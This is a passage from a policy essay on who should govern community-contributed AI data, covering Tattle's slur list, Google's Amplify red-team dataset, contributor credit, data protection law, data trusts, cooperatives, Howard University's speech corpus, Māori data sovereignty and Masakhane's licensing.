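The licensing question became urgent when Tattle considered offering the slur list to social media platforms. The platforms have a huge market in India and little in-house knowledge of Indian abuse, so the list could protect many people. Tattle had to consider whether companies that had ignored the problem for years should get the list for free and, if they paid, whether contributors should receive royalties. The Mozilla Foundation says trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse on platforms, already use the datasets behind Uli, Tattle's browser plug-in for hiding abusive posts, and contributors can't hold a meaningful vote on a use that has already begun.

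Most interviewees did not want such a vote. They regarded dealings with platforms as outside their expertise and left them to "the people leading the project". When pressed, they leaned towards free access. One called the arrangement unfair but thought that "not engaging with big tech platforms is not an option", since the companies would never fix the problem unprompted. Many contributors also had much more pressing worries than online abuse. Some of the journalists had faced physical violence, and one asked why Tattle was trying to solve this problem.

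The exception was a woman who had worked on an earlier dataset as a researcher and returned as a contributor. She questioned the licensing terms and wanted more independence and control over the dataset. Tattle's own report also describes a participant who wanted the contributions released under a licence, even a commercial one, with credit to the contributors.

The vote on the second subject suggests that interest in collective governance is not limited to activists. Given five concrete options on a matter they understood, the same kind of people chose one and then argued over its definition. The licensing question was abstract, concerned a field they did not know, and came after much of the work was over. A fairer test would present contributors with a real offer that states which platform wants the list, what it will pay, if anything, and what it may do with the list.

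Still, Tattle's experience is evidence against schemes that need constant participation. Its contributors changed from project to project and had demanding jobs, and some saw themselves as dealing with one staff member rather than an organisation. A membership body that needed a monthly quorum would soon fail. Contributors would have much less to do if the steward handled routine requests and they voted only on new kinds of use. They should also be able to take back decisions they hand over, because they may trust the current staff but not their successors.

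The evidence for any stronger claim is thin. The 12 interviews included Tattle staff, so "most contributors" may mean six or seven people, from two projects at one organisation. The lead author also helped run the prompt-writing project and draft Tattle's principles on pay and governance, and people may hesitate to criticise a project to someone who works on it. Tattle had no working system of collective control, so the study cannot show whether one would have succeeded. It also cannot show what women, Dalits or queer people who never attended a workshop would want done with a list of insults aimed at them. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues treat governance as an open question.

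### Google's Amplify Initiative

Google Research and Makerere University in Uganda agreed simpler terms with contributors, whose rewards varied by country and included payment, certificates and "data authorship". *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda, which trained 259 professionals, including nurses, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, to write questions likely to draw a harmful answer from a chatbot. Of these, 155 contributed to the finished dataset of 8,091 questions in English and six other languages, among them Luganda, Akan and Nigerian Pidgin. They worked through an Android app, usually in sprints of two to four weeks, and labelled each question by topic, type of harm and the social group it concerned.

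*Amplify Initiative* credits its data authors, which is unusual. The paper's byline lists them collectively as "Data Authors", and an appendix gives their names. Google then released the dataset openly. In the company's announcement, also called *Amplify Initiative*, Rashid (2025) suggested that the data authors may one day be able to track how their work affects AI.

*Amplifying Global Voices* (Rashid, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expanded set of 10,044 questions from 213 experts, now including South Africans. Training a safety classifier on these questions raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma model at spotting culturally unsafe questions from 32% to 75%. Because the data and code are public, a researcher in Kampala can check that figure without requesting anything from Google.

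Contributors received credit but not control over their data. An academic author can usually object to a new edition of her work, but an Amplify data author has no practical way to object when someone trains a model on her data. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that the data could be used to discriminate and say they are exploring ways to share it responsibly, although few options remain once files are openly released. Tattle was more cautious, offering its list of slurs and stereotypes from the Hindi project only on request.

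Neither approach is clearly better for every dataset. Amplify's approach suits professionals who write about common local misconceptions, know from the start that the results will be public, and benefit from listing the work on their CV. It suits people writing about their own abuse much less well. Its main advantage is that telling contributors about open release before they start avoids later disputes over how the data is used.

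### Credit by name when the subject is dangerous

Researchers have traditionally hidden the names of people they study. *Using Real Names of Disabled Participant-Contributors to Practice Citational Justice in Accessibility* (2025) challenges this practice. Its author works with blind people who are sometimes her colleagues and intellectual partners, and who deserve to be cited like any other expert. Real names make a researcher more answerable for how she describes people, since readers know whom to ask. Anonymity, however, offers privacy, deniability and room to speak frankly. Red-team data makes this choice harder, because contributors deliberately write things they do not believe.

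One Amplify question from Uganda repeats a myth about how men of a named ethnic group avoid HIV. Others ask whether an ethnic group in Malawi is really suffering discrimination or just complaining. These are good test questions because they are ugly, but a rival or an angry relative could take one out of context and present it as the contributor's own opinion. Many questions are also in the first person, such as those about a father's cancer screening or a husband's anxiety. Amplify's experts sometimes wrote as other people, so a reader who knows the author cannot tell whether a question describes the author's own family.

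Keeping the list of names apart from the questions gives contributors some protection, but less than it seems. Amplify had 155 authors from five countries and seven professional fields, an average of between four and five for each of the 35 combinations. The paper shows questions with their country and topic. If the public rows keep both, a reader who looks up the listed authors' jobs could often narrow a question to a handful of possible authors, and one detail in the text might then identify the person who wrote it.

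How the project recruited its contributors matters even more, because naming them can reveal why they were recruited. If a project recruits people living with HIV, its author list discloses their status, whereas a named physician who writes about HIV reveals nothing about her own health. In a small group, crediting the members who want it can also expose those who don't. If eleven members of a twelve-person support group appear by name, neighbours can guess the twelfth.

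Some Ugandan participants in the Amplify pilot worried about repercussions for writing adversarial questions about sexual orientation. Rashid and colleagues discuss this as a possible source of "social desirability bias", meaning that people may hold back what they think others will disapprove of. That is a fair concern about the data, but the participants' fear was also reasonable. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 punishes "promoting" homosexuality with up to 20 years in prison, and a prosecutor may treat a red-team prompt as promotion. The right response is to make the topic optional and pool such questions without author codes.

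Being named as the contributor of a question that mocks a minister may be safe this year and dangerous after the next election. As with any doubtful field, the safer default is to withhold names at first and let people claim credit when they choose. This delay hurts a young researcher who needs the credit now, but a certificate can help because she can show it to an employer without appearing on a public list. Projects can also credit organisations, as Tattle's report did by naming the four that worked on its slur list.

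The project should still credit a contributor who understands the danger and wants her name on the work. Tattle's report names most of its prompt writers, with short biographies, and many were journalists and activists with a public record on these subjects. Hiding their names would protect them little and deny them credit. The project should ask contributors about credit at the start and again before release, when they can see what they wrote.

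### One person's consent and a group's interest

A contributor can agree to risks to herself, but not on behalf of a sister she mentions in a prompt or everyone who shares her ethnicity. A Chichewa question in the Amplify data includes the claim that customs of Malawi's Sena people spread HIV and survive because they are part of the culture. Developers could use it, like the Korean participants' attacks, to train a model either to resist the prejudice or to repeat it. Even if the writer is Sena, the writer's signature is not an agreement between the Sena and whoever uses the data.

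One contributor's refusal to share can also deprive thousands of people of a better filter without giving them a say. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues draw on work by Lina Dencik and others who argue that data governance relies too much on individual rights and procedures and so overlooks how data systems affect relations between groups. That criticism is only partly right, because individual rights at least have identifiable holders, while a group needs someone to exercise its rights on its behalf.

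Group consent is simplest where a people already has institutions that its members recognise, such as a tribal council. Other groups, such as Hindi-speaking women or people who stutter, have no such body. Where leaders do exist, giving the community a veto can mean giving it to the community's most powerful men. A religious council might refuse to approve prompts about abuse within the community, for example, and those at most risk would lose the chance to describe it.

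A group review with limited powers would avoid the worst of these problems. The reviewers could narrow a release, delay it or require the removal of material that endangers people outside the project, but they would not see who wrote what. Some of them should come from the subgroup that the data concerns, so that queer members review the prompts about queer people. A contributor's refusal would still be final for her own recordings and ratings, whatever the majority wanted. The panel could not consent on the group's behalf, but it could catch harms that contributors missed.

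### What data protection law requires

The law covers individual contributors in some detail. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a project run from a German university even if its contributors live in Nairobi. It requires a legal basis for any use of information about an identifiable person. Consent is one of six possible bases, and it is valid only if it is free, specific, informed and unambiguous. Contributors must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, although withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful.

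The GDPR bans the use of data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health, sex life or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. For projects like these, the exception is usually explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can fall under this ban even if it reveals someone's sexual orientation only indirectly, for example through a partner's name. A free-text reason that mentions the contributor's own HIV test result is health data about her, and a rating from someone the project recruited as a patient very likely is too, but an invented prompt about HIV is not health data about its writer.

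The GDPR gives researchers more freedom to reuse data. It treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of collection if the project has suitable safeguards, and its preamble accepts consent to an area of research when nobody can yet specify the study. A separate exception lets researchers use sensitive data without consent where EU or national law provides for it. However, Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU law defines the term in its operative provisions. A company that trains a commercial chatbot and publishes a paper about it could therefore claim to be doing scientific research, and a contributor could reasonably disagree.

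The EU may soon settle this. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a definition as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the member states would keep the present definition of personal data and clarify the rules on pseudonyms. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), objects that the text creates "massive loopholes for AI". The *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* from Science Europe, an association of research organisations, asks for a definition that explicitly includes reproducibility research, which would help outsiders check published safety results. Negotiations with the European Parliament had not yet begun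 when that statement appeared on 27 November, so the existing GDPR still applies to any project starting now.

An organisation that collects personal data must tell people at the time who will receive it, even if it will replace their names with codes before sharing it. The Court of Justice held in 2025 that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone, but the duty still applies to the organisation that collects it. A consent form that promises to share "only anonymised data" is therefore inadequate if it doesn't mention the AI company that will receive the data.

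Kenya, where some of Amplify's contributors live, passed a Data Protection Act in 2019 that resembles the GDPR. Both treat ethnic origin, health, belief and sexual orientation as sensitive data, but the Kenyan Act also lists marital status, property and the names of close relatives. Sending sensitive data abroad requires the person's consent and proof of proper safeguards, so a team that uploads labelled recordings to an American website needs specific permission for the upload. The Act allows further use for research on condition that nobody publishes the data in identifiable form, so a project that wants to credit people beside their prompts cannot rely on that rule and needs their agreement to be named.

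Chenai Chair says in the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that some countries have yet to refine their data protection law, and that people there give language data without being sure what it is for. A written agreement may be these contributors' only protection. A project working in several countries should therefore give all contributors the terms that its strictest jurisdiction requires, including the right to withdraw, and name a person who will respond to withdrawal requests.

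## Choosing who holds the data

A promise to honour withdrawals or refuse certain uses is only as reliable as the party that has to keep it. Contributors usually deal with one project manager, who may have left by the time a company asks for the data. They need a data steward that will outlast the project, and they need to know what they can do if it breaks its promises.

### Comparing the candidates

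Six kinds of steward could realistically hold feedback, red-team or dialect data. The table gives the usual position of each. The times are rough expectations for a routine request, not measurements.

| Steward | Whom it must serve | Who appoints and removes the people in charge | Who pays | Speed | Likely conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company | Its board and shareholders | The company | Days | It profits from the uses it approves |
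| University | Its educational mission | Its governing board | Grants, then the general budget | Weeks to months | Its researchers compete with applicants, and its funders want access |
| Community organisation | The purposes in its founding document | Its board or members | Grants and donations | Days to weeks | It depends on a funder that wants the data |
| Data trust | The beneficiaries | Whoever the trust's terms name; a court can also remove trustees | User fees, members or public money | Weeks | A trustee has ties to an applicant |
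| Cooperative | Its members | The members, with one vote each | Members and user fees | Weeks, or months if members vote | Some members want income and others want caution |
| Indigenous authority | The people or tribe | That people's own institutions | Tribal funds, grants and licence fees | Depends on when its council meets | Leaders have family or business ties to applicants |

The developer has the most money and the best security engineers, but also the worst conflict of interest. Redhead, Bowden and colleagues point out in *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* (2024) that under British law even the directors of a company with social aims owe their duties to the company rather than to its members. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed tax breaks and other incentives for companies that accept limited duties of loyalty to the people whose data they hold. Delacroix and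 Lawrence replied in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019) that a company can't put those people first while also earning as much as possible from their data, and compared such a company to a doctor who takes a commission on the drugs she prescribes. A developer is a tolerable steward for data that contributors want everyone to have, such as the Amplify questions, because it has little left to decide after publication.

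A university has secure computers, lawyers and an ethics board, and it will probably still exist in fifty years. But contributors cannot vote out its governors, and the professor who rules on a request may be competing with the applicant to publish. A nearby university is usually better than a distant one. BigScience, an international project that built an open language model in 2021 and 2022, planned to leave its text with "data hosts" from the same region or culture as the people who supplied it. Jernite, Pai and colleagues (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, argue that a local host can better judge whether a request fits what the suppliers intended, and that it helps if host and supplier are under the same law. The hosts would give researchers access for specific purposes, so that others could check results without the project publishing all the text. BigScience was still setting up this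 arrangement when the paper was written.

A community organisation is the most likely to know whom a leak would hurt, but its funders can influence what it does with the data. The Tucson Indian Center has offered health care, job training and housing help to Native people in Tucson, Arizona, since 1963. Baysa, Lopez and Fred write in *Governing Our Data on Our Own Terms* that for years nearly all the data the center collected was designed to answer someone else's questions. An organisation that pays its rent from a grant will find it hard to refuse the funder a copy of its data.

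Every steward needs a written rule for conflicts of interest. Anyone with a stake in a request should declare it and leave the decision to others. When the whole organisation has a stake, as a developer does, an outside body has to decide.

### How a data trust works

A trust deals with conflicts of interest more strictly than the other arrangements. The idea comes from fourteenth-century England, where crusaders put their land in a friend's name before they left, and some came home to find that the ordinary courts would not make the friend give it back. A separate court began to enforce the friend's promise. Delacroix and Lawrence want to use the same device for personal data. Applied to forty people who have recorded speech in their dialect, their proposal would work as follows:

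1. The speakers agree on written terms. These might allow speech recognition research, forbid voice cloning and charge companies a fee.
2. Each speaker places her rights over her recordings in the trust and so becomes one of its beneficiaries. Independent trustees exercise the rights for all forty.
3. The trustees decide where the recordings are kept. They can leave them on a university's server, or pay another trust with better engineers to look after them.
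4. A developer applies to the trustees, who check the request against the terms and negotiate on behalf of the whole group.
5. If the developer breaks the agreement, the trustees withdraw permission and demand that it delete the data.
6. A speaker who dislikes the trustees' decisions can move her rights to another trust. If the trustees have broken their duty, she can go to court.

The trustees owe the beneficiaries a fiduciary duty, which means undivided loyalty. This is stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. A trustee who owns shares in a speech company should not vote on that company's application, even if she thinks the deal is a good one. Trustees may receive a fee for their work but may not profit from their position in any other way.

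The duty also makes it easier to hold trustees to account. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness, but in a claim against trustees, according to Delacroix and Lawrence, the trustees must show that they acted impartially, prudently, openly and loyally. A court can order trustees to follow the terms, make them hand over improper profits or replace them. But it cannot recall a file that strangers have copied, and a trustee without money or insurance cannot pay for the damage.

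Lawyers disagree about whether data can be held in trust. A 2019 legal report for the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, said that it cannot, because data is not property. Delacroix and Lawrence answer that trustees hold rights, which need not be rights to a physical thing. The trustee of a bank account, for example, holds a right to be paid by the bank. Their argument seems sound for English law, but it does not settle which rights over data a person can transfer.

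### Rights that trustees cannot take over

The most useful rights for a trustee would be the GDPR rights to see personal data, move it elsewhere and have it erased. Delacroix and Lawrence concede that the GDPR does not provide for transferring these rights to a third party, so their full proposal needs a change in the law. The GDPR does let people authorise a non-profit body to complain to a regulator, go to court and, where national law allows, claim compensation. A person can also already appoint an agent for some purposes. Britain's regulator, for example, accepts access requests from someone with written authority. But an agent acts on one person's instructions and can't bargain using forty people's combined rights.

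The Data Trusts Initiative, a British programme that funds pilots, adds that countries differ in which rights they give people over data. A trust for speakers in five countries might hold five different sets of rights. The GDPR's rights cover only personal data, so they no longer apply if a project removes identifying details so thoroughly that nobody can recognise a contributor. A trust that held only those rights would then have no control over the data.

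This objection is weaker against trusts for feedback data than against the trusts Delacroix and Lawrence mainly had in mind. They were thinking of data that people leave behind on phones, loyalty cards and social media, where a company already has the only useful copy. A red-teaming project creates its data on purpose and can give the only useful copy to the trustees from the start. Contributors can also transfer copyright in their prompts to the trustees, and the project can transfer its rights in the collection. A developer who wants the data then has to sign a contract with the trustees, whatever the GDPR allows.

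### Cost and unequal power

Trustees need insurance, accounts, legal advice and someone to answer email. If this costs $30,000 a year, it is about seven times what Tattle would have paid all its prompt writers if they had all attended every workshop. User fees could cover it for a dataset that companies badly want, but the trust would then have a financial reason to approve applications. A small project would do better to share trustees with other projects than to set up its own trust.

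Delacroix and Lawrence also worry that only people who already understand data will join, so trusts would help those who need them least. They consider assigning everyone else to a publicly funded default trust, as some countries do with pensions, but warn that this would be paternalistic. A feedback project can avoid the problem by enrolling every contributor when it collects the data. However, contributors then lose the choice between competing trusts, which Delacroix and Lawrence regard as essential. Forty speakers of a small dialect are unlikely to have even one trust, let alone a second to switch to.

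Research ICT Africa's *Data trusts to support participatory data governance in South Africa?* (2022) warns that trustees whom nobody challenges could become a convenient way for companies to obtain the data of poor communities, "for the benefit of an elite few". Colonial governments also called themselves trustees of the land and people they exploited. The paper points out that at least 16 million South Africans, more than a quarter of the population, live under customary law and settle disputes through traditional community processes. A trustee's duty does little for someone who doesn't know she has data rights and would never go to a formal court to enforce them.

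This is a strong argument against copying the English model, but a weaker one against pooling control. Research ICT Africa also observes that more than 11 million South Africans belong to stokvels, savings clubs whose members pay into a shared pot and take turns to draw on it. People who can run a stokvel can probably run a committee that decides who uses their recordings. The organisation's later paper, *African data trusts* (2022), finds "significant limitations" in importing foreign models but sees benefits in trusts that build on African values and history. A steward in such a place should offer a complaints process that is free, in the local language and independent of the courts. Complainants also need to be able to win a remedy, such as a halt to new access.

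### What the pilots achieved

The ODI ran three data trust pilots that ended in March 2019. According to Out-Law, a law firm's news service, they covered recordings of wildlife, food waste, and energy and parking data in the London borough of Greenwich. The institute found "huge demand" from organisations that wanted to explore data trusts. It also found that trusts would have to balance accountability with timely decisions, according to UKAuthority's *ODI says data trust pilots highlight potential*. Involve's *Designing decision making processes for data trusts*, which draws on the same pilots, suggests that trusts may be most valuable when there are many providers, many possible uses and real disagreement about them. A large speech collection might meet these conditions, but a slur list with eight authors and one interested platform does not.

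The next three pilots, chosen by the Data Trusts Initiative in 2022, involved data about people. They were the Brixham Data Trust, in a Devon fishing town; the Born in Scotland Data Trust, attached to a study of young children; and the General Practice Data Trust, for the records of family doctors in England (University of Cambridge, *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?*, 2023). The Scottish project ran until 2025. Its topics were participants' preferences, the professional status of trustees, the involvement of children and new ways to link data (Bell, *Data Trusts for Health Research*, 2025).

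The General Practice pilot is the most useful for drafting a trust's constitution, although its researchers never intended to set up a working trust. The pilot came after the health service in England announced in 2021 that it would collect patients' records for research unless they opted out, and more than a million people did so within a month. Redhead and colleagues surveyed 184 patients and 86 doctors, interviewed 18 people and held two focus groups. Most people were willing to share their data for research that helped the health service, but they disliked profit-making and feared "a compliant board of trustees". Many in the focus groups had worked in health care or took an active interest in it, so the wider public may hold these views less strongly.

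Redhead and colleagues propose a charity in which voting members can appoint and remove trustees. Trustees would serve limited terms, and some would retire in rotation, so that no clique could keep control. Committees could include patients and make binding decisions on access, and companies could pay higher fees than academics. Unlike a traditional trust, the charity would be a legal person able to sign contracts. However, a charity has to benefit the public, and this one would serve the public at large, not only the patients who supplied records. A contributor to a slur list might want a trustee who is loyal to her and the other contributors, even when the public would gain from a wider release.

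The pilot that has come closest to handling AI training data is the Choral Data Trust Experiment, in which 15 amateur choirs across the UK recorded songs written to train AI models (*My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice*, 2024). The Serpentine, a London gallery, led the work with King's College London and others. Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training* reports that the partners drew up a legal and governance framework for the recordings, and that they learned most about the difficulty of making decisions together and the limits set by law. The white paper from Serpentine Arts Technologies (2025) puts the word "Trust" in the project's name in quotation marks. Choirs are an easy case because they already meet every week, have committees and face no danger if others hear their recordings.

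No data trust appears to hold preference or red-team data. GPAI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, which drew on 45 practitioners and researchers and the law of 11 jurisdictions, referred to "the distance still to travel", and later pilots have done only part of the remaining work. A trust proposed today would be an experiment, and anyone proposing one should budget for lawyers.

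### Data cooperatives

A cooperative gives more direct control to the people the data came from. Members own the organisation, each has one vote whatever the size of her contribution, and together they elect and dismiss the board. Delacroix and Lawrence note that a trust can work similarly if its terms oblige trustees to keep consulting beneficiaries. The difference is that trustees would still owe a duty of loyalty to a beneficiary who was outvoted.

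At MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative founded in 2015, account holders choose which studies may use their own data, while members vote on how the organisation is run. A similar split would suit a collection of dialect speech. Each speaker would decide whether companies may use her voice, and the members would decide what to charge and whom to employ. This split would not suit red-team prompts that four people wrote together.

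Cooperatives need members to keep participating, which Tattle's experience suggests is a lot to ask. They also normally have to keep a register of members. For a dataset of queer speech or of prompts by undocumented migrants, that register would be the most dangerous file the cooperative held.

The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 recognises cooperatives as a way for people to negotiate over data together, but its preamble states that GDPR rights are personal and cannot be waived. A cooperative therefore has the same difficulty as a trust in taking over those rights, and needs contracts, copyright or control of the only copy instead.

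### Howard University and Google

Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, DC, is the best-known community-minded steward of AI data. In September 2023 Howard and Google announced Project Elevate Black Voices, which would record African American English for speech recognition. Heldreth (2023), in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, explains that Black users often change how they speak to help devices understand them, so the recordings Google gets from its own products contain little natural dialect. Google would provide money and equipment and receive a licence for commercial use. Howard would recruit the speakers, own the data and decide who else could have it.

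The team held events in several cities with Black panellists who lived and worked there. People could ask awkward questions about privacy before they signed up for three weeks of recording. The team collected 600 hours of speech from 32 states, which Howard University and Google released in June 2025. Howard said it would at first give access only to researchers and institutions within the network of historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs). It would consider others later and give priority to those whose work fits the values of "inclusivity, empowerment, and community-driven research".

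The arrangement gives Black institutions a valuable resource that others must ask them for, which they rarely have in AI. HBCU researchers get a head start on publications, and Howard can turn away a company that wants to clone voices or profile speakers. The Hilltop, Howard's student newspaper, reports that the recordings are stored on campus servers and that researchers also use them to study how to tell real voices from fake ones. Speakers of the dialect should also benefit if Google's products recognize their speech more accurately.

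Contributors have less power than the word "community" suggests. Neither announcement mentions a vote for them, a seat on a committee or a share of any income. A contributor who dislikes a decision can complain to Howard, but Howard's governors are not accountable to her. The announcements also don't state what the licence cost, how long it lasts or what happens to Google's models if Howard objects to a use. Howard is formally independent, but its main partner also paid for the project.

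Access does not appear to have widened since the release. Howard Magazine describes the dataset as "currently open to researchers at HBCUs", and Howard University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence says HBCU teams have first access. Both pages are undated, so Howard may since have admitted others without much publicity.

Google can train on recordings that most outside auditors cannot use to test Google. Researchers at HBCUs are an important exception, but a researcher in Nairobi or at a consumer group could not run such a test. The promise to favour applicants with the right values does not solve this, because an auditor's job is to publish unwelcome results, and a steward could honestly decide that a critic of its partner was not working in the community's interest.

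Auditors can instead use the Corpus of Regional African American Language, a public collection of interviews with more than 220 speakers. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) used 10,036 utterances from its roughly 160 hours of audio to study why speech recognition fails. The corpus is about a quarter the size of Howard's and covers fewer places. Many of its speakers may also have spoken more formally than usual, as people tend to do with strangers. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) therefore kept only interviews in which an African American interviewer knew the speaker well, and just 48 qualified. Companies can also train on a public corpus, which makes it a weaker test. Howard could help a great deal by running outsiders' tests on its own servers, without letting anyone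 download the recordings.

### Indigenous data sovereignty

Howard's authority comes from owning the recordings. Indigenous data sovereignty instead rests on the claim that Indigenous peoples have a right to govern data about their members, lands, languages and knowledge because they have a right to govern themselves. On this view, a linguist who has signed consent forms from forty speakers still needs to approach the people's own institutions.

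The best-known principles for governing Indigenous data are the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Collective benefit means that an Indigenous people as a whole should gain from the data, and authority to control means that they decide how others use it. Responsibility means that those who work with the data must show how they support the people's self-determination, and ethics means that the people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage. The alliance wrote CARE to complement the older FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR makes data easier to share but does not address who should benefit. CARE does, but it does not settle which body holds the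 authority when two claim it.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster owned by five tribes in the far north of New Zealand, has put similar ideas into practice. In 2018 it asked the public to read Māori sentences aloud and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days, which it used to build speech recognition for the language. It shares its data and tools under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori concept of guardianship. Te Hiku regards itself as the data's guardian rather than its owner. Anyone who wants to use the data must ask, and the benefits should return to Māori. Te Hiku rejects open release because, it argues, most Māori lack the money and computing power to profit from open data, while large companies have plenty of both.

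Te Hiku shows that a small organisation can refuse access and still produce working technology. It owed much of its success to the trust it had built over decades as a radio station, which a new steward would lack. It also controls only the data it holds. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech recogniser, released in 2022, on web audio that included 1,381 hours labelled as Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku had collected in its campaign. A steward can protect high-quality recordings with careful transcripts, but it cannot stop companies from training on a language once its speakers broadcast in it.

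Some Māori want to go further. In November 2026 the technologist Amber Craig told an Indigenous technology summit that Māori should keep their data from companies that "don't care about us" and would sell it back to them. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports that Craig sees information as a living treasure with its own genealogy, for people to look after rather than own. Craig's community at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting ground, is considering how to recover data about its land and water and host it there. Local hosting would make the community's authority visible and harder to ignore, but someone at the marae would have to install security updates.

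International bodies have adopted much of this language. *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* (Park, 2026) summarises an article by Park and Gio Lugo Miole, both of the United Nations University, that calls for Indigenous peoples to have real authority over how AI developers use their data and languages. In October 2026 UNESCO published the conclusions of a meeting it held with Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), the conclusions favour "data commons", in which communities set the terms for access to their linguistic and cultural data. The conclusions are not binding, and the accompanying training programme has room for only five or six projects. AIthropology Lab also notes that it is awkward for a technology company to help convene a discussion of the terms on which communities share data.

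### Who speaks for a community

Critics can rightly object that no steward in the table really represents the people it claims to protect, and none of the usual replies fully answers this objection. Howard does not represent every Black American, and five northern tribes do not represent a Māori contributor from the south. Many Native people in Tucson live away from their tribal governments, and a centre that serves them is not a government.

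Elections let people remove a bad steward, but they work poorly for minorities within a group. Suppose 100 members elect a board of five, each member has five votes, and ten members are queer. If queer and non-queer members each vote only for their own candidates, the 90 non-queer members fill every seat. Reserving one seat for a queer member ensures that someone raises the minority's concerns, but the other four board members can still outvote her. Low turnout makes the problem worse, because if only twelve people vote, seven of them can decide the result.

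A veto protects minorities better, but it can block all data sharing. *A one-size-fits-all approach to data-sharing will not suffice* reports interviews with 25 members, nine of them Māori, of a New Zealand study that has followed the same people since birth. Participants suggested that the study might have to decline a request if even one member objected. If a study has 1,000 members and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of objecting to a given request, the chance that nobody objects is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so about 63% of requests would fail. A unanimity rule is workable for a dozen people who wrote a slur list together, but not for a large speech collection.

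A narrower veto, which lets people block only the uses that would endanger them, works at any size. Queer members, for instance, could stop the release of recordings with gender labels but not an ordinary test of speech recognition. An outside organisation can cast the veto on their behalf, so that nobody has to come out to the rest of the board. For places where men dominate customary institutions, Research ICT Africa suggests supporting new data communities, such as one formed to advance women's rights in a particular area.

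Under a written mandate, contributors state which decisions the steward may make for them, for how long, and how they can end the arrangement. The steward then has authority over only those contributors' data, and has no right to announce what "the community" thinks of AI. A group review with limited powers can still protect people outside the project, and the steward can listen to them even if they didn't elect it.

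Anyone who rejects a steward as unrepresentative also has to say who should decide instead. Whoever publishes the data, usually the researcher who has the password, also decides for everyone, and nobody can reverse that decision. If the data stays with the developer, the party with the most to gain decides. A steward with a narrow, revocable mandate is better than either option, even if only forty people gave that mandate.

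Most projects can get these protections without founding a new organisation. An existing university or community organisation can hold the data under a written agreement that borrows the useful parts of trust law: loyalty to the contributors, no decisions by anyone with a stake in the request, published reasons for decisions, and a power for contributors to dismiss the people in charge. Milne, Sorbie and Dixon-Woods (2021), in *What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance*, distinguish between involving people upstream, when the rules are made, and involving them continuously. Busy contributors will often prefer upstream involvement, provided that new kinds of use are referred back to them. Where an Indigenous people has an institution that its members recognise, the project should ask that institution first and should not collect the data without its agreement.

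## How Masakhane and other African language groups share data

People who want communities to control AI data often cite Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers who build technology for African languages. Its name roughly means "We build together" in isiZulu. Masakhane is neither a trust nor a cooperative, and most of what its projects have published is open to anyone, including the companies whose power its admirers hope to limit. Other African groups have tried to charge those companies through licences, but these are too new for anyone to know much about how well they work.

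### How members make datasets and who releases them

Anyone who accepts Masakhane's code of conduct can join. Members meet online every week, find collaborators, gather and label text or speech, train models and write papers together. Masakhane counted more than 1,000 participants from 30 African countries in its early years. *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright, Innovation, and Access* (Okorie and Marivate, 2024) reports that it had passed 2,000 researchers by 2024. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) The network rejects "parachute research", in which outsiders collect data and leave, and tells foreign laboratories that its members are not just annotators or translators.

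The people who make a Masakhane dataset are therefore often the people who want to use it, unlike Tattle's or Amplify's contributors, who mostly had no use for the datasets they contributed to. This is not true of everyone, though. MakerereNLP, which produced text and speech data in East African languages, drew partly on voice recordings that members of the public donated.

Each project chooses its own release terms, within limits set by its funders. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, list the terms of four projects. Masakhane MT (translated research papers), MasakhaNER (text with names and parts of speech marked) and NaijaNLP (whose output included a lexicon of Nigerian hate speech) chose CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that allows any use, including commercial use, as long as the user gives credit. MakerereNLP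 chose CC BY-SA, a "share-alike" licence that also requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to use the same licence.

Funders strongly influence these choices. Lacuna Fund's *Guidance for Dataset Hosting and Documentation* (2022) leaves room for local ownership but expects data to be widely accessible. LINGUA Africa, a 2026 grant programme run by Microsoft, the Gates Foundation, Google.org and the Masakhane African Languages Hub, goes further. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* states that all supported projects "will be expected to contribute openly licensed resources". Microsoft lists 26 winners, including a speech dataset on maternal and child health in five languages and a project on access to justice for women and girls in Malawi. If either project records real patients or clients, its team will have to reconcile the expectation of open licensing with the speakers' safety.

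### Values and templates, but no access policy

None of Masakhane's main public documents sets out a formal access policy, which would specify who receives a request, on what grounds they can refuse it, how long they have to respond and where an applicant can appeal.

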